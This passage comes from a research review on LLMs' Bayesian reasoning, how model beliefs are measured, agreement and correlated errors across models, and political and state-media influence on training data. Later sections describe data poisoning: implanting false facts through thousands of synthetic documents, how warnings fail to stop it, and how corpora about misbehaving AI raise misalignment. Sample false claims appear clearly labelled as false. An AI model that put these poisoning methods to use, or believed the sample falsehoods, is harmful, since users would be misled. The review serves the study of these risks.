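Chlon and colleagues accept that language models are not exact Bayesians, since their forecasts change with the order of the examples in a prompt. They argue that it is more useful to ask how much log loss this adds. They showed two Qwen2.5 models 256 random flips and compared their next forecasts with a Bayesian's. The extra loss was 0.020 bits per flip for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.011 for the 14-billion-parameter one. These losses are small, since a fair coin flip carries one bit of information.

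They also split the loss into two parts: the loss of a forecast averaged over all orders of the examples, and the extra loss from using just one order. Suppose a Bayesian forecasts 0.6, and a model forecasts 0.5 in one order and 0.7 in the other. The model's average forecast matches the Bayesian's, so the first part is zero. Using a single order adds about 0.03 bits of loss.

Log loss can make a sizeable error look small. In this example, the 7-billion-parameter model's forecasts still differed from the Bayesian ones by about four percentage points on average. After 256 flips of a fair coin, a Bayesian's posterior has a standard deviation of about three points, so the model's error was about as large as the remaining uncertainty. An error of this size may not matter for predicting the next flip, but it would matter for estimating the coin's bias.

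Chlon and colleagues also checked whether the models were simply reporting the share of each outcome so far. After a few flips, the forecasts were closer to a Bayesian's than to that share. The difference had vanished by 256 flips, when the two methods give nearly the same forecast anyway.

How much order sensitivity increases the loss also depends on the task and the model. When the models answered questions from a set of documents, averaging over document orders reduced the loss by 0.10 nats per token for a Qwen model but by only 0.01 for a Llama model.

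### Carrying out Bayes' rule as a calculation

A model may be able to apply Bayes' rule to a problem even if its own forecasts do not follow it. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) invented worlds with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments. They told each model the prior and how probable each result was for each class, then asked for the posterior as results came in. Models did badly when they had to answer immediately, but several recent open-weight models came close to the exact posterior when they could reason first.

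In a harder version, no formula gives the answer, so a simulation is necessary. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified this need, but when it couldn't run a simulation, it sometimes made up the output. Once it could run code, it wrote a working simulation and came close to the correct posterior. Stronger models already existed when Filbry and colleagues published, so the failures may be out of date.

The researchers supplied the hypotheses, the prior and the likelihoods. A model that can do this calculation may not have learned from its training text in the same way.

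### What counts as a model's belief

These studies use "belief" for different measurements. It can mean the answer a model gives, the probability it states in words, the probability it assigns to each possible next token, or the information that a simple classifier, called a probe, can extract from its activations.

Even the probabilities that models state may not reflect a single belief. Filbry and colleagues asked models for the probabilities of related events and looked for contradictions, such as giving 0.6 and 0.5 to two outcomes of which exactly one must happen. Someone who bought both bets at those prices would pay 1.10 for a certain return of 1. With each question in a separate conversation, most models gave contradictory answers in more than half of the cases. With related questions in the same conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 10% of cases and a Gemma 4 model in one case out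 of 30. The models could give consistent probabilities when their earlier answers were in the conversation, but no single probability distribution described their answers across conversations.

A model's activations can contain information that it does not use in its answers. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) studied models that recommend one of three flights after seeing a traveller's earlier choices. They compared two versions of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, one trained on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian, which are sometimes wrong, and the other on the flights that travellers chose. The first matched the Bayesian's recommendation 84% of the time and the second 69%.

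They then used probes to extract each model's beliefs about the traveller's preferences and fed these into an explicit Bayesian calculation. The first model's recommendations were about as good as its extracted beliefs allowed, but the second model did not use all the information in its beliefs when making recommendations. Transferring the first model's beliefs into the second improved the second model's recommendations, but they were still worse than the first model's, so the two models also differed in how they acted on beliefs.

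*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that in the early rounds of strategic games, beliefs extracted from models' activations followed Bayes' rule more closely than the beliefs the models stated. In *BayesBench*, Jiang and Efroni (2026) tested seven models with 3 billion to 70 billion parameters. Larger models were better at inferring a hidden quantity from evidence spread over a conversation, but not reliably better at predictions that depended on that quantity.

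Probes can find information that the model does not use. Researchers can check for this by changing the activations and seeing whether the output changes. Chlon and colleagues found that probes could recover the number of heads and the number of flips almost perfectly from a Qwen model. When they copied the relevant part of the activations from one prompt into another, the forecast for the second prompt moved more than 85% of the way to the forecast for the first. Copying randomly chosen parts had almost no effect. The model therefore uses the running count, at least for coin flips.

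Whether two models seem to agree can depend on the measure. If they give a claim probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99, both will answer "true", although the first is nearly undecided and the second nearly certain. If they give it 0.49 and 0.51, they will answer differently, although their probabilities are almost the same.

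## Whether models trained on different data agree

Researchers could test whether models converge regardless of who curates their data by training one model design on several corpora that share no documents. They would need several runs per corpus, each with a different random seed, to measure how much disagreement comes from the seed alone. If two runs on the same corpus disagreed on 30% of questions and two runs on different corpora disagreed on 34%, the choice of corpus would add only four percentage points of disagreement.

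*DataDecide* (2025) comes closest to this design. It provides models of up to 1 billion parameters, trained on 25 corpora, with three seeds at the largest size. But its purpose is to predict which corpus gives the best test scores, and two models with the same score may answer different questions correctly.

Other comparisons mostly use models that companies have released, which differ in design, size and later training as well as in data. Their data also overlap. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, found that the open model OLMo 3 shares seven training datasets with SmolLM3 and seven with Marin-8B. Developers also train models on text that other models wrote. A model trained on another model's answers will copy some of that model's mistakes, so the two will agree without separate evidence.

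Even with honest samples of the same kind of text, models may need a lot of data before they agree. *Forecasting Corpus-Sampling Disagreement in Masked Text Reconstruction* (Krishna, 2026) compared copies of a simple program that fills in missing words by counting which words occur near each other. The copies were fitted to two independent samples of the same text collection. Making each sample four times as large reduced their disagreement by only 5% to 40%, whereas a decline in inverse proportion to sample size would have reduced it by 75%. Krishna attributes the slow decline to contexts that rarely appeared in the samples. Disagreement between small neural networks trained on the same samples fell much faster.

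A curator can also change a model by changing how the corpus treats one subject. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on corpora that differed in how they discussed AI. Adding artificial documents about AI systems that behave well reduced the models' score for misaligned behaviour from 45% to 9%, while adding documents about badly behaved systems raised it. Further training reduced these differences but did not remove them.

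### Similar representations inside models

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that as models become more capable, their internal representations (the lists of numbers they compute for each input) converge, even if one model learns from images and another from text. They suggested that models are approaching a shared statistical model of reality, and called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

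The numbers that represent an input in one network don't correspond to those in another, so researchers compare relations between inputs. One method checks whether the ten inputs nearest to a given sentence are the same in both networks. Others compare the similarities between all pairs of inputs.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that these global measures can rise with network size even when two networks have nothing in common. Suppose two networks assign unrelated random numbers to the same 1,000 inputs. Centred kernel alignment, a popular measure, gives a similarity of about 0.09 if each network assigns 100 numbers to each input, but 0.5 if each assigns 1,000. The expected overlap between an input's ten nearest neighbours in one network and its ten nearest in the other is 1% in both cases. Many studies also report the best match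 among all pairs of layers. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs and two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so deeper networks have more chances of a high score.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs of one network so that they no longer matched the other's, and measured how far the real score exceeded the shuffled ones. The convergence in global measures largely disappeared. Networks still agreed on which inputs were neighbours, even across images and text, but not on how far apart the neighbours were. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that studies reach different conclusions because their measures use different criteria for agreement.

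It is also unclear how much of this similarity comes from shared data. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) cites evidence that overlap in datasets and tasks makes representations more similar. But *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes similar representations in networks trained on different image collections, while noting that nobody fully knows how widely this holds.

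*Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) measured how similarly 67 language models distribute their attention over the words of a text. Agreement averaged 0.82 between models that differed only in their seed and 0.76 between models from different labs with different data. The figure for unrelated documents was about 0.01. Changing the lab and the data therefore made only slightly more difference than changing the seed, although the seed comparisons all used small *Pythia* models.

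But models with similar representations can have different beliefs. Two models might both place "Crimea belongs to Russia" close to "Crimea belongs to Ukraine", because the sentences are about the same subject, and still disagree about which is true. *Convergence Without Understanding* compared 16 models on 800 problems and concluded that models with similar representations can reason differently. Conversely, *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) found image classifiers that performed equally well with very different representations. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects on philosophical grounds that similar internal structures don't by themselves show that models represent reality.

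### Shared mistakes

Models from different companies often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. For 349 models on another set of questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed.

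Random choice is too low a baseline for how often models give the same wrong answer, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If 75% of wrong answers go to one option and the rest split evenly between two others, two independent learners that are both wrong will agree 59% of the time. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) estimates a separate baseline for each question from how often other models' wrong answers coincide. This correction also hides any mistake that all the models learned from the same data.

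Shared errors, whatever their cause, make agreement weaker evidence of truth. Suppose two models each answer 70% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors are independent and random, they are right 94% of the time when they agree. If instead they are both wrong on the same 20% of questions and choose the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, they are right only 83% of the time when they agree.

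When models make the same mistakes, a majority vote can do worse than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Yet for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly.

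*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar problem in forecasting. Across 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. If three forecasters are equally accurate and their errors are this correlated, averaging their forecasts is only as accurate as averaging 3/(1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2, independent forecasts. Adding more similar models would never raise that number above 1.3. Some of the correlation comes from the events themselves, since a surprising outcome makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

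Shared errors can also distort research that uses one model to judge another. Kim and colleagues found that model judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same one. Several studies of political bias rely on models as judges.

### Where political views agree and differ

Most models give similar answers to broad political questions. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) cites a study in which 96.3% of models fell in the left-libertarian quarter of the Political Compass, an online questionnaire. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gave the same questionnaire to five models in English, Spanish and French. All 15 results were on the economic left and 14 were on the libertarian side, although the models' exact positions shifted with the language.

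Ceron and colleagues provide the best evidence that models can acquire similar political views from separate corpora. They chose OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia because the models' training data do not overlap. They classified samples of the data with language models and found that left-leaning documents were 1.7 to 2.6 times as common as right-leaning ones in the pretraining corpora. The corpora also had a similar balance of opinion on eight policy issues.

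Ceron and colleagues measured the models' own views with 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, each in 72 versions. The models' positions on the eight issues correlated at 0.88 with the positions in their training data. Ceron and colleagues suggest that differences in curation may have little effect on the overall political balance. But all three corpora are mostly English, so their curators probably drew on many of the same communities of writers.

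Chinese and American models also agree more than one might expect. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared ten models from each country with thousands of people on two surveys of moral and social values. All 20 models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. Asking in Chinese, or telling the model to answer as a Chinese person, reduced this tendency only slightly. Training on the same English text and training on American models' output could both contribute.

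The differences are clearer on subjects where a government has an official position. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), every model except DeepSeek agreed that China violates human rights in Xinjiang and that its territorial claims in the South China Sea are unjustified. But Mistral and Gemini joined DeepSeek in supporting China's governance of Tibet, so the models did not simply divide by country. Some models also changed their position when the researchers reworded a question.

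Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1*, compared DeepSeek-R1 with OpenAI's o3-mini-high on 1,200 questions based on Chinese-language news. They asked both models each question in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese, which produced 7,200 answers. DeepSeek-R1 showed more propaganda than o3-mini-high, and its bias extended to culture and lifestyle. The scoring combined human ratings with ratings from GPT-4o, which is also an OpenAI model.

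Matching differences also appear inside the models. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) searched for internal features that occur in only one of two models. It found a feature for Chinese government control only in the Chinese model Qwen, and one for American exceptionalism only in Meta's Llama. These comparisons can't show whether the differences come from the original training text or from later training by the developer.

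### How state media reach models abroad

A government that controls the text available for training can influence models it does not regulate. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched 189 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, an open training dataset, for long passages that matched articles scripted or promoted by the Chinese state. They found matches in 1.64% of documents, about 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned certain political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news website, so filtering out those sites would miss most of them.

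The researchers further trained Llama 2, a model with 13 billion parameters, on Chinese documents. After training on 6,400 state-scripted articles, its Chinese-language answers were more favourable to the government than the original model's in almost 80% of comparisons. Other state-controlled news and ordinary Chinese web text had a similar but weaker effect. The model's answers in other languages also became more favourable, especially in languages that share characters with Chinese.

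They then asked commercial models the same questions in Chinese and English and compared the answers. Nine people judged 70 pairs of GPT-3.5 answers about China, all translated into a single language, without knowing which answer was which. The judges chose the answer to the question asked in Chinese as more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time, compared with about 50% for questions on other subjects. The difference also appeared with real users' questions. When a language model judged the answers, the difference was larger for Claude Opus (88%) than for the smaller Claude Sonnet (69%).

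In the last study, Waight and colleagues examined 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of one language. Where the press was less free, models were more likely to describe the government favourably in the local language than in English. The researchers later repeated their main tests of commercial models on newer models and found the same patterns.

The evidence for each step is good, but nobody outside the companies can compare a commercial model with a version trained without state media. Writers in a country may also favour its government for reasons other than state media. Waight and colleagues argue that state media best explain the results of their six studies taken together.

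State media can make up a much larger share of text in less common languages. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) collected 118 million state-media articles and found that they account for up to 17.8% of web training data in Uyghur. A curator can filter out these articles but cannot recover what censorship kept people from writing. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes both problems in Russian text. Its developers filtered out state propaganda and point out that Russian law suppresses opposing views on some subjects, so the official view is over-represented online.

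### The Pravda network

Evidence that disinformation websites have corrupted chatbots' answers is weaker. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated claims from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites, in 33% of their answers. The Decoder reports that NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the network has about 150 sites, which mostly republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers.

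*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) failed to replicate the result. The team asked four chatbots 13 questions repeatedly from Manchester and Bern. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported the false claims, and 34 (8%) mentioned Pravda sites, usually treating the claims as disputed or unverified. The team also criticises NewsGuard for counting some answers as repeating a claim when they had identified it as disinformation. However, only five of the 13 questions came from the NewsGuard test, so this was not an exact replication.

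Almost all the mentions of Pravda sites came in answers to very specific questions, such as ones about supposed biological laboratories in Armenia. Alyukov and colleagues therefore blame "data voids", subjects on which reliable information is scarce. Maristany de las Casas (2025) warns in *Talking points* that hostile states may target such voids. But these chatbots can search the web, so neither audit shows that the false stories changed the models' weights during training.

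### Which false facts take hold

Experiments that add false facts by further training give a clearer picture of what protects a model. In the work described earlier, Slocum and colleagues tested 24 false facts of four kinds:

- Events after the model's original training data ended, about which it had seen no contrary evidence.
- Earlier events, such as a false claim that a golfer rejected a move to a rival league in 2022.
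- Subtle technical errors, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane.
- Claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as the inverse cube law.

Slocum and colleagues found only the last kind to be fragile. Contrary reports about an isolated event therefore offered little protection, while a large body of connected knowledge offered more. The probability that the original model gave to the false answer predicted success well, explaining about 60% of the variation on most measures. This is roughly what we would expect if the new documents had to outweigh earlier evidence.

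Beliefs typically began to change after 2,000 to 10,000 documents. Varied documents made the model more likely to use a false fact in related tasks, but not more likely to repeat it when asked directly. A single curator can supply this variety by inventing news articles, textbooks and academic papers that support one another.

Warnings and signs of poor reliability had little effect. The claims took hold equally well whether the documents cited real institutions, fictional ones or none. When the researchers began every document with a notice that it was false, belief dropped only for claims that contradicted basic knowledge. In the experiments with source tags, by contrast, models first had a chance to learn each tag's record. The researchers did prevent the false beliefs by training the model on conversations in which it was instructed to *pretend* that the claims were true.

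Larger models believed the false facts at least as strongly as smaller ones, across a range of 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Longer reasoning before an answer made little difference, and models switched between the false fact and the true one during their reasoning in at most 10% of cases. The researchers also trained a probe to distinguish true statements from false ones. It detected most of the implanted facts, but it missed all the ones about recent events and three of the five about earlier events.

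A curator may not need to state the false belief for a model to learn it. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) trained models on first-person reactions to situations and found that the models acquired the belief behind the reactions. In Llama models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, the effect remained after the researchers removed test situations that closely resembled the training ones.

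Slocum and colleagues added the false documents after the original training, with no corrections among them. Their experiments therefore don't show what happens when the data contains both true and false accounts throughout training. Krestnikov trained models on both from the start, and the models showed no preference for the truth when the false answers followed one consistent rule.

### Whether independent sources explain agreement

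These results suggest that models agree most on claims supported by many independent sources, and least on claims with few such sources. Suppose each source is right about a yes-or-no question 80% of the time, and two curators each train a model that adopts the majority view among its sources. With one independent source each, the models agree 68% of the time. With 25 each, they agree 99.9% of the time and are almost always right. But if every source in both corpora copies the same original, the models always agree, and both are wrong 20% of the time.

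Several findings fit the first part of this pattern. Krishna's word-filling programs disagreed longest about rare contexts, and the chatbots cited Pravda sites mainly on obscure subjects. In *LLMpedia* (2026), GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek and Llama each wrote an encyclopedia from the same starting point, and only 7.3% of subjects appeared in all three. External evidence confirmed 79% to 89% of the models' claims about those shared subjects, compared with 65% to 79% for subjects that only one model covered. However, models that cover different subjects do not necessarily contradict each other, and the share of claims that the evidence contradicted was nearly the same for both groups of subjects.

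Models don't always agree more on topics with more independent sources. Colombian law probably has far fewer sources in the training data than American law, yet models that got a question about it wrong usually gave the same wrong answer. DeepSeek differs from other models on Xinjiang even though many independent reports exist. This suggests that a developer's choices can outweigh the number of sources. The American values of Chinese models may come from shared training text rather than independent evidence.

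The pattern therefore seems to be a better guide to how well a claim resists one curator than to whether models will agree. A direct test would need to count independent origins rather than documents, which is difficult even with an open corpus. The Pravda network's 150 sites mostly repeat other people's material, and most of the Chinese documents that matched state media came from websites with no obvious connection to the state.
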